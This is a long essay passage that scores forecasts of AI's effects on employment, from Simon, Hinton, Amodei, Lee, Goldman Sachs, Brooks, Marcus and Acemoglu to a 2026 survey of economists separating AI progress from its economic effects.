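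Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has also held up unevenly. They gave accountants a 94 percent chance of being automatable. They gave application software developers only about 4 percent, because software development seemed to require originality. Thirteen years later, AI has changed developers' work more than almost anyone's. Frey and Osborne may have made the mistake Susskind described, of assuming that a machine would need the same abilities as a person. They mentioned a period of a decade or two, which would end between 2023 and 2033.

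Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor who once ran Google's business in China, said in a January 2019 interview on CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI would displace about 40 percent of the world's jobs within 15 years. He also said that artificial general intelligence wouldn't arrive within 30 years and might never arrive. He expected mass displacement without it because he thought so much work was repetitive.

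More than half of Lee's 15 years have passed. If AI has so far displaced about 1 percent of jobs, as the American evidence suggests, the total would have to double every 16 months to reach 40 percent by January 2034. That is possible, since new technologies sometimes spread that fast. Lee's "possibly never" about machines is harder to defend than it was in 2019, because Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, though the proof doesn't show that Claude is generally intelligent.

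### Goldman Sachs and the missing layoffs

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has publicly revised its forecast for more than three years. In March 2023, its economists estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. That number made headlines, but the economists expected AI to replace only about 7 percent of American workers and to help most of the others.

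| Date | Estimate for US workers |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | AI replaces about 7% |
| August 2025 | AI displaces 6 to 7%, with a range of 3 to 14% |
| June 2026 | About 9%, or 15 million people over a decade, "reallocated to new positions" |
| October 2026 | Up to 9% "displaced", and slower hiring lowers employment by another 3% |

The last three estimates come from *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The change from 7 to 9 percent is small compared with Goldman's 2025 range. The description changed more, since "displaced" sounds much worse than "reallocated".

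Displacing 15 million workers wouldn't necessarily cause high unemployment. Spread evenly over ten years, that is 125,000 workers a month, while American employers lay off about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month. If each displaced worker took six months to find another job, about 750,000 of them would be unemployed at any time, adding less than half a percentage point to the unemployment rate. Today's low layoffs are therefore consistent with Goldman's estimate, as long as the losses are spread evenly.

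Goldman expects job losses to be uneven. Its economist Joseph Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady when the economy was growing and fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, without recovering afterward. Firms seem to put off reorganizing until they have to cut costs. If half of the 15 million workers lost their jobs in one bad year, monthly layoffs would rise by nearly 40 percent.

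In November, Goldman's economists wrote that 2026 had begun with fears of a wave of AI layoffs but the layoff rate had stayed historically low. They forecast no recession for 2027 and expect one more year of little hiring or firing "before AI displacement begins to have a larger impact in subsequent years" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

The article's headline, which says that Goldman considers the wave "just delayed", is slightly unfair to the bank, which had suggested in October 2025 that the full effects might not appear until a recession. But Goldman has never set a date that it could miss, because the ten years in its 2023 report begin once companies have adopted AI widely, and the report doesn't give a date for that.

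### When "delayed" becomes "wrong"

A forecast with a deadline is wrong if the event hasn't happened by then, even if it happens later. In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Simon was right that it could happen, but someone who had planned around his date would have been 30 years early.

Before the deadline, confidence should fall gradually. Suppose someone gives Amodei's forecast a 50 percent chance of being right, and thinks that if it is right, the losses are equally likely to arrive in any month from May 2026 to May 2030. If *p* is the original chance and *F* is the share of that period that has passed without the losses, the new chance is

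*p*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *pF*)

By December 2026, seven of the 48 months had passed, which lowers the chance only from 50 to 46 percent. If the losses have not come by May 2029, it will be 20 percent. The calculation treats the losses as sudden, but they would more likely build up over a year or more. Unemployment of 4 percent now is therefore also evidence against 10 percent next spring, so the chance should fall somewhat faster.

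A revised forecast should be scored separately, and the original forecast's score should stand. It also helps to compare how far the predicted date has moved with how much time has passed. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted a machine that could design better machines, after which "it will no longer be necessary for people to work." In 1962 he guessed that it would come in 1978, but by 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years. The date had moved back 16 years in eight. When a predicted date moves back by at least a year for every year that passes, the event is getting no closer, and the reasoning behind the date deserves less trust than the forecaster gives it.

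Goldman's explanation for the delay has the advantage that the next recession could disprove it. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, Briggs found that employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. If the next recession raises unemployment by three points, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI should fall by about an extra 12 percent and stay down. If it falls no more than in other occupations, or soon recovers, Goldman should give up the explanation rather than wait for another recession.

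The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, offers a rival explanation, which is that managers may keep people whose work AI can do because they like having someone to boss around or to share the blame. If that is the main reason, the jobs could last for many years, although managers who are short of money may be less willing to keep them.

### The scores so far

| Forecaster | View of machine intelligence | Claim | Deadline | Result for machines | Result for jobs |
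|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will soon be able to do any human work | People will still have jobs | 1980 to 1985 | Wrong | Right, but the machines never arrived to test it |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI will beat radiologists | Stop training radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Right for some findings, late for general reading | Wrong |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI will soon be better than people at nearly everything | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | Open | Open, far behind |
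| Altman, 2025 | Rapid progress toward very capable AI | Whole categories of jobs could vanish | None | "Roughly right", in his view | "Pretty wrong", in his view |
| Suleyman, 2026 | Human level on most professional tasks | AI will automate most office work | August 2027 | Open, depends on the test | He gave no figure for job losses |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Originality and social skills are barriers | 47% of US jobs at high risk | Loosely 2023 to 2033 | Mixed | They made no forecast |
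| Lee, 2019 | No general intelligence for at least 30 years | AI will displace 40% of the world's jobs | January 2034 | Open, looks doubtful | Open, far behind |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | Takes no position | AI will displace up to 9% of workers | About a decade | Open | Open |

Most of the deadlines in the table haven't passed, and the table isn't a fair sample, so it doesn't show that forecasts of large job losses always fail. Failed forecasts are easier to remember. People remember Hinton's remark because radiologists are thriving, but few remember who correctly predicted that automatic exchanges would replace telephone operators.

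The table also can't show whether believing in machine intelligence makes someone worse at forecasting jobs. Hinton, Amodei and Suleyman expected rapid progress and set deadlines of ten years or less, so their forecasts can be checked sooner than Lee's. Only Hinton's deadline has passed so far. His forecast failed mainly because of scan volumes, payment rules and the two-thirds of a radiologist's day spent on work other than reading scans. An expert on neural networks had no special reason to know about these.

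## How forecasts of small effects have held up

Some people expect AI to have little effect on jobs because they think machines will stay limited. Others expect jobs to stay much the same whatever machines can do. The claim about machines and the claim about jobs need to be scored separately, as with forecasts of large losses.

### A left turn across traffic

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane helped write the routine-task rule in 2003 and published a book, *The New Division of Labor*, a year later. MIT News summarized the book in its headline, *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write*. Levy and Murnane thought computers couldn't take over driving in traffic, among other tasks. A left turn across oncoming cars involves so many factors, they wrote, that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what a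 driver does.

Levy and Murnane gave no deadline, but in 2010 Google announced that it had cars driving themselves in ordinary traffic. A book passage reproduced in *Frank Levy and Richard Murnane* compares their 2004 book with that announcement to show how much technology had surprised people. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, cites estimates of about 1,800 such cars in five American cities in August 2025.

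Those cars routinely turn left, so the claim about machines was wrong. As Susskind explained, it failed because a machine doesn't have to follow the rules a person follows. In a draft paper on truckers, the sociologist Karen Levy (2021) observes that it now matters less whether people can clearly define a task and repeat it.

The matching claim about jobs has held up better. The 2003 paper predicted that computers would have little effect on truck driving, and most driving jobs still exist. If each of Waymo's 1,800 cars did the work of three full-time drivers, the fleet would replace about 5,400 people.

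### Rodney Brooks's dates

Brooks has worked in AI for 50 years, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of dated predictions, and he has scored them every January since. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In the summer of 2026, he reviewed the list again in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) and scored several predictions early because he no longer saw any way for them to fail.

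| Event | Brooks's date | What had happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo planned to reach ten cities by the end of the year |
| A driverless taxi service in one major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere | Not before 2032 | Waymo's looks much like this, but with remote staff |
| A robot that carries a package from the van into the house | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
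| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts language models |

Brooks thinks his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. They have done better than those of the people he was arguing against. He keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. By January 2026, the deadlines for 18 of them had passed, and none had come true.

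A "no earlier than" prediction is fairly safe, though. It still counts as right if the robot never arrives, so Brooks can be wrong only by naming too late a year, which he may have done once. In his January scorecard, he says that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the service he didn't expect before 2032, and that it came eight years early. He doesn't mark himself wrong, because remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do and because Waymo doesn't always stop where the passenger wants. But he now accepts services with remote staff for his prediction about 50 cities. If he applied that rule to both predictions, he would still be right about the 50 cities but probably wrong about the single city.

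The looser rule is better for forecasting jobs. Suppose one remote helper can look after 20 cars. Brooks would be correct that the cars aren't driverless in the sense people meant in 2018, but 19 of every 20 drivers would still have lost their jobs. The number of helpers depends on how often the cars need help, and Brooks expects that frequency to determine whether the business makes money.

The number of helpers needed also depends on whether all the cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections. A company that hires enough helpers for an average day will have too few on a day like that.

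Brooks grades himself generously on language models. He predicted that the next big thing would be something beyond deep learning, but he explains in his scorecard that language models run on deep networks with even more layers than earlier ones. He was right about when the next big thing would arrive, and he admits he had no idea what it would be.

He predicts that the robot hands companies can deploy will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, though he hasn't forecast total employment. If he is right about hands, robots are unlikely to replace cleaners, cooks and nurses for another decade, even if language models learn to do all office work.

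### Gary Marcus's bets

Marcus has turned many of his doubts about language models into predictions that people can check. In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. If a single system can do at least three of them, Marcus loses. Musk hadn't answered a week later, but other people had raised the stake to $500,000.

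| In 2029, AI won't be able to | How the claim looked in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a movie and say accurately what is going on | Unclear; leading models still made most of their simple mistakes with images |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it | Unclear; it depends on how reliable is reliable enough |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Holding up; Brooks knew of no lab robot that could get around a cluttered home with a single step in it |
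| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unclear; few programmers could do it either |
| Turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check | Probably wrong |

The year's mathematics makes the last claim look weak. When Claude raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to lie on the critical line in August, Anthropic reported that Claude had also written a computer-verifiable version of the proof. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. It's easier for a model to formalize its own proof than someone else's, but a model that can write 17.4 million lines of valid Lean can probably do both.

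At the end of 2024, Marcus agreed on a harder version with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, Brundage's side of the bet makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of success above 20,000/22,000, or about 91 percent.

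Three of the ten tasks are to write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays that could win an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. AI has to do at least one of these, because the other seven are not enough. The Riemann proof does not qualify as such a discovery, because the bet requires "little or no human involvement" and Alpöge guided Claude for months. In September, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) still cited prize-worthy novels and the models' tendency to make things up as differences between people and machines.

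Marcus may well win this bet, but we would learn little about jobs from his win. Few jobs require work good enough to win a Pulitzer, and a machine that did the other seven tasks would already be writing legal briefs and large programs.

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) was highly confident that AI would replace less than 10 percent of the workforce that year, and probably less than 5 percent. He also expected companies to hype AI agents that would be "far from reliable", except perhaps in very narrow uses. A year later, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

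He deserves credit for his prediction about agents. Newport reports in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that no other kind of work got an equivalent of the coding agents that year, and that ChatGPT Agent once spent 14 minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu. But the prediction about the workforce was very easy to get right, because ten percent of American workers is about 16 million people. Even Kai-Fu Lee's forecast that AI will displace 40 percent of the world's jobs in 15 years implies an average of less than 3 percent a year.

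Elsewhere on the list, Marcus predicted that reasoning mistakes and invented facts would "continue to haunt" the models. Almost nobody believed that the models would stop making mistakes in 2025, so he deserves little credit for predicting that they wouldn't. These predictions also leave open how good the models would become while still making mistakes.

Marcus did worse when he predicted the pace of progress. In 2022 he suggested that AI might be "hitting a wall", and at the end of 2024 he considered this largely confirmed. He could argue that he meant only "pure scaling", or improving results just by making models and their training data bigger. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning and from giving models more time to reason. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that pretraining, the stage in which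 models learn from huge amounts of text, has kept working too.

Marcus has been right about jobs so far. In April, he wrote in *9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)* (Marcus, 2026) that large changes would probably have to wait for more radical advances in AI, "which could be a decade or more away". Some of his nine reasons don't depend on how capable the models are, so they can hold even if models get much better at mathematics. For example, he thinks many companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. His argument that AI can rarely replace a whole person, because it is good at some things and bad at others, depends more on what the next models can do.

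Marcus has also warned since 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. Marcus (2026) admitted in November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, that investors' enthusiasm had lasted much longer than he expected, but he took the recent fall in AI shares as a sign that the bubble was popping. Even if it is, the models will keep their current abilities. A crash would affect jobs mainly by making AI more expensive or slowing its development.

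### Acemoglu's ten years

Acemoglu forecast in 2024 that firms would automate 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, and that this would add less than 0.1 percent a year to total factor productivity. In a 40-hour work week, 4.6 percent is just under two hours.

The forecast runs to about 2034, and even then national statistics may not show whether it was right. Productivity growth can change by a percentage point from one year to the next, which would hide a contribution of 0.07 points, so checking his inputs is more useful.

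| Input | Acemoglu | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | Most newer AI raters find more directly exposed tasks than GPT-4 did |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | No direct measure, but two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 used AI |
| Labor saved on each automated task | 27% | 45% on short professional tasks, about 23% on finished software |

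Both time savings in the last row are calculated from gains in output. The 81.3 percent gain in Merali's experiment becomes a saving of 45 percent (0.813/1.813), and the 30 percent rise in software releases that Demirer and colleagues found becomes 23 percent (0.3/1.3). Acemoglu's 27 percent therefore looks too low for a single short task but about right for a finished product.

The 23 percent, which comes from research on computer vision, is probably too low as well. Suppose 30 percent of tasks are exposed, firms automate half of them, and the saving stays at 27 percent. The gain is then

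0.30 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 2.3 percent

This is more than three times Acemoglu's estimate, but still only about 0.2 percent a year. He may well be wrong about the exact figure but right that the gains will be modest.

The gap in young people's employment is another rough check on Acemoglu's forecast. His inputs imply that AI would save the labor of 12 workers in every 1,000 after ten years, and the shortfall of young workers in the ADP payroll records had already reached about that level by June 2026. The match is a coincidence, and a missing job isn't the same as saved labor. Still, if AI caused even half of the shortfall, the firms in those records are ahead of the pace his inputs imply.

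In May 2026, Fortune (2026) still placed Acemoglu in the patient camp, along with Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor. New models could settle this camp's doubts about what AI can do, but companies would still struggle to reorganize around the technology.

### Capable machines and slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely mostly on that difficulty. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because companies, workers and laws adapt slowly even when inventions come quickly. They think more highly of AI's potential than Marcus does, though they reject the idea of a superintelligence that escapes human control. They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their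 own interests, but they set no deadline for either prediction.

So far events fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account. In November 2026 a machine helped settle a problem from 1859, and US unemployment was 4.0 percent. But AI has spread among Texas firms far faster than electricity spread among factories, which fits their account less well. They could answer that letting employees use a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a company around it. That's reasonable, but unless they say how much rebuilding they expect by a given date, almost any amount will fit their forecast.

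Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI development for Tesla's self-driving system, made a bolder forecast in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expected artificial general intelligence in about a decade but thought economic growth would stay on its trend of roughly 2 percent a year. He pointed out that growth had continued at about the same rate when computers and mobile phones arrived.

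Karpathy's date is around 2035, so both parts of his forecast are still open. The comparison with computers is a good reason to distrust forecasts of a sudden boom, but computers never came close to doing everything a person can do. The growth trend is also a poor guide to jobs. American growth stayed fairly steady through the decades when farming lost most of its workers, so Karpathy could be right about growth even if AI displaced a great many people.

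### All the forecasters together

In the next table, the rows separate forecasters who expected very capable machines from those who stressed what machines couldn't do. The columns separate those who expected large effects on jobs from those who expected small effects or slow change.

| | Large effects on jobs | Small effects or slow change |
|---|---|---|
| **Very capable machines** | Hinton: machines late, jobs wrong. Amodei: machines open, jobs far behind. Altman: machines "roughly right", jobs "pretty wrong", in his own view. Suleyman: machines open, no figure for jobs. | Simon: machines wrong, jobs right but never tested. Narayanan and Kapoor: both open, on course. Karpathy: both open, on course. |
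| **Limited machines** | Frey and Osborne: machines mixed, no forecast of job losses. Lee: machines doubtful, jobs far behind. Goldman Sachs: no view of machines, jobs open. | Levy and Murnane: machines wrong about driving, jobs right so far about drivers. Brooks: machines mostly right, no forecast for jobs. Marcus: machines mixed, jobs right so far. Acemoglu: inputs look low, total open. |

A few of these placements are debatable. Goldman Sachs takes no position on machine intelligence, and it is in the lower row because its forecast doesn't assume very intelligent machines. Brooks is on the right only because he expects robots to arrive late, which rules out their replacing workers soon.

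The table partly supports the idea that skeptics have been more wrong about machines, while people who forecast large job losses have been more wrong about jobs. Nobody on the left of the table has yet been right about large job losses. In the bottom right, Levy and Murnane underestimated the machines, and Marcus probably did too, but jobs changed about as little as they expected. Lee fits both parts of the pattern because he looks too pessimistic about general intelligence and too quick to predict job losses. Brooks and Simon don't fit, because Brooks was mostly right to doubt the machines and Simon was too optimistic about them.

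### Whether the pattern is real

These forecasts are famous, and people often collect famous forecasts to make a point. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it leaves out Simon's successful forecast about jobs. A reader who relied on it would conclude that no forecast about AI has ever been right. It includes the quote that Minsky said *Life* had made up, and it lists Simon's forecast of machines that could do any human work as a failed forecast of general intelligence.

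A broader sample partly confirms the pattern for machines. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, compared forecasts from several groups with what AI achieved over the next 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected in six months mostly took between six and 18. Todd has an interest in finding that AI moves fast, but he says he also underestimated it.

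Skeptics weren't the only people whose forecasts were too low, and that mistake is specific to a particular time and kind of machine. Recent forecasts have tended to be too low for software and mathematics, while forecasts for cars and robots have usually been too high. The executives on Brooks's list, for example, expected too much of self-driving cars. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed futurists' predictions in 2022 and found them generally wrong.

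If, as Todd found, company leaders predicted AI's abilities only a little too early, then a poor grasp of the technology can't explain why Altman was "pretty wrong" about jobs, or why Amodei's job forecast is so far behind schedule.

Open deadlines are a bigger problem, because they favor anyone who expects little change. Someone who predicted every January from 1958 to 1997 that no computer would become world chess champion that year would have been right 39 times out of 40. Forecasts that AI won't replace many workers this year can build up a similar record and then fail in the one year that matters, so the scores on the right of the table are less impressive than they look. Among forecasts of large job losses, only Hinton's has clearly passed its deadline, and it concerned a single occupation.

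Leaving out the vague claims, such as those of Altman, Amodei, and Narayanan and Kapoor, weakens the pattern further. The most precise remaining forecasts are Lee's 40 percent, Goldman's 9 percent and Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks, all due between 2034 and roughly 2036. If Goldman is right that firms put off replacing people until a recession, a single recession year before those dates could raise the scores on the left and sharply lower several on the right.

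## Forecasting transformative AI as two separate questions

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Whether we get it depends on how capable AI becomes and on how AI that capable would affect output and jobs. The forecasts made by Hinton, and by Levy and Murnane, show that someone can do well on one of these questions and badly on the other, so it helps to forecast them separately and then combine the answers.

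Let *p* be the chance of rapid AI progress, *R* the labor force participation rate you expect if it happens, and *N* the rate you expect if it doesn't. Your overall forecast should then be

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*N*

### Two forecasters who agree by accident

Here are two invented forecasts of American participation in 2050:

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 5% | 60% |
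| Participation if it happens | 45% | 57% |
| Participation if it doesn't | 59% | 60.25% |
| Overall forecast | 58.3% | 58.3% |

The first forecaster's average is 0.05 × 45 + 0.95 × 59, and the second's is 0.60 × 57 + 0.40 × 60.25. Both come to 58.3, even though the forecasters disagree about how likely rapid progress is and how much it would shrink the labor force. The first thinks it is very unlikely but would take 14 percent of adults out of the labor force, while the second thinks it will probably happen and would take out about 3 percent.

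Someone who considers language models mimics could easily be the first forecaster, who is calm about jobs only because they don't expect the machines to arrive. Noah Smith is closer to the second, since he accepts that machines may surpass people at everything and still expects most people to have jobs. If rapid progress does come, the two forecasters' predictions will differ by 12 percentage points, or about 32 million of the roughly 270 million people aged 16 and over in the United States.

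Nobody can tell from 58.3 alone which beliefs produced it. Financial markets pose the same problem. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) mentions an argument that real interest rates should rise if AI is about to transform the economy, and that they haven't. Investors may doubt that advanced AI is coming, or they may expect it but doubt that it will change much, and either doubt would keep rates where they are.

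### What economists expect from rapid progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked both questions in one survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected answers from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents first gave overall forecasts for the American economy. They then gave the chance of each of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do in 2030, and forecast the economy again for each one:

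- **Slow progress:** AI is a good assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, it can write a book good enough for a Pulitzer, and robots can help in any home or factory.

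An ability counts only if the machine does the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation or habit could delay its use. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent.

| Economists' median forecasts for 2050 | Recent figure | Overall | If progress is rapid |
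|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Median household income, adjusted for inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

The "overall" column already includes the 14 percent chance of rapid progress, so it isn't a forecast for a world without it. If progress is slow, the economists' median forecast for participation is 59.2 percent. Medians taken across many people don't have to satisfy the formula, but these nearly do. A 14 percent chance of 55.0 percent participation and an overall forecast of 58.3 percent together imply 58.8 percent if progress isn't rapid, which is plausible for a mixture of slow and moderate progress.

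To estimate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compare the rapid and slow scenarios. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. They attribute "roughly half" of the fall from today's 62 percent to AI, although their own calculation puts AI's share at 60 percent. They attribute most of the rest to an aging population. The 11 million people are about 7 percent of the labor force that would otherwise exist. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace a similar share of workers within about a decade, without assuming that machines will come close to outperforming people at most tasks.

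The economists also expect unemployment of only 6 percent in 2050 if progress is rapid. This is consistent with 11 million missing workers if most of them have stopped looking for jobs.

The forecast increase in growth is larger than it looks, because an economy doubles in 28 years at 2.5 percent a year and in 20 years at 3.5 percent. But the United States has had ten-year periods with growth above 3.5 percent before, most recently from 1992 to 2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

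In their written explanations, the economists most often cited slow adoption, with electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned aging, trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. None of these reasons depends on how the machines work. The other groups gave similar answers:

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth in 2050 if rapid | Participation in 2050, overall | Participation in 2050 if rapid |
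|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI company and policy staff | 62% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 59% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The median forecasts are very uncertain. If progress is rapid, the typical economist's 80 percent range for 2050 is 45.5 to 61 percent for labor force participation and 1 to 7 percent for growth. So the typical economist who forecasts 55 percent participation also sees a one-in-ten chance that more than half of all adults will be neither working nor looking for work.

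### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

Before the survey came out, Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded, in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." There is a good case for this. As Cunningham points out, Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, effectively assumes that AI won't get any better, while the forecasts of enormous growth assume that it will soon do everything. If they all made the same assumption about what AI can do, they might agree.

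Karger and colleagues tested this on their own respondents with a variance decomposition. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, as the average squared distance from the mean. They pooled the economists' forecasts, including the ranges each economist gave, and divided the variance of the pool into four parts. For participation in 2050, the result was:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
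|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about participation, given AI progress | 56.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about participation, given AI progress | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI progress | 3.5% |
| Disagreement among economists about AI progress | 0.2% |

The second and fourth rows measure disagreement, and the figure in the second row is about 200 times the figure in the fourth. For growth in 2030, the corresponding figures are 16.1 and 0.3 percent.

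The share can be as small as 0.2 percent even though the economists' estimates of the chance of rapid progress varied so much, with a quarter of them below 7 percent and a quarter above 20. Suppose two economists put the chance at 7 and 20 percent but agree that rapid progress would lower participation by 4 points. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 × 4, or about half a point. Two others who agree on the chance could easily differ by 8 points about what participation would be. Because variance is based on squared differences, an 8-point disagreement counts 256 times as much as a half-point one.

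Cunningham would be right about a group that expected rapid progress to have much larger effects. If the economists had thought it would cut participation by 40 points, the dispute over whether it is coming would have mattered far more. The 0.2 percent comes from a group in which nearly everyone gave rapid progress low odds and most expected it to have moderate effects. Cunningham was comparing published forecasts, some of which assume full automation within a decade or two. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme beliefs about AI.

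### What the survey can't separate

The second row of the decomposition (39.7 percent) also includes disagreement about things other than the effects of AI. Two economists who agree about AI can still disagree about retirement ages and immigration in 2050.

Some disagreement about AI progress is counted there too, because the decomposition treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. Economists disagreed most about this distinction. The middle half of them put the chance of slow progress anywhere from 17 to 60 percent, and their median forecasts for growth in 2030 were 2.0 percent with slow progress and 2.6 percent with moderate. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that including this disagreement would raise the share of the variance in growth attributed to disagreement about progress from 0.3 to about 2 percent, still well below the share attributed to disagreement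 about effects.

Each scenario also combines mental and physical abilities, so two people who imagine "rapid progress" may have different machines in mind. Karger and colleagues found that respondents who departed from the description mostly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Since the survey closed, AI has likewise progressed far more in mathematics than in household robotics. It's hard to say whether the probability of the full scenario should now be above or below 14 percent.

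Between 11 and 21 percent of the economists' answers, depending on the question, were incoherent, and Karger and colleagues left them out of the decomposition. For example, an economist might give rapid progress a 40 percent chance and say participation could then be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent, but give an overall range of 57 to 60 percent. The two ranges can't both be right, because the wide range makes up 40 percent of the overall belief. Some of the incoherence may come from the statistical curves the researchers fitted to the answers rather than from the economists' own confusion.

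The survey page also displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts toward the past. People also find it hard to take an extreme assumption seriously. In the draft *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that in two years of work on the economics of AI he never really asked what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks that it might happen and that "things would go bananas." Some of the respondents, who had only eight hours, probably didn't take the assumption literally either. Their forecasts for rapid progress may therefore be too close to today's economy.

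An older survey shows how much the wording of a question can matter. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of all occupations it was 2116. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, not what employers would use. If a machine can do every task better and more cheaply than a person, it can do the tasks that make up every job. The researchers either thought jobs involve something beyond their tasks or answered without comparing the two questions. Quoting only one date could make AI researchers seem either alarmed or relaxed.

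### A one-time gain and lasting growth

Cunningham summarizes two of the highest published forecasts, which are far above anything in the survey. In a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, machines become able to do all work within 20 years and growth reaches about 18 percent a year, which doubles output roughly every four years. Everyone stays employed, but wages fall by about 85 percent, a drop that Simon's argument from comparative advantage does not rule out. In GATE, a model from Epoch AI, growth reaches 30 percent a year by 2035.

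Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years. GATE assumes that society invests the amount that is best for it in the long run, about $25 trillion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $448 billion on capital projects that year, according to an Epoch estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. The real economy was therefore already far from the model's path.

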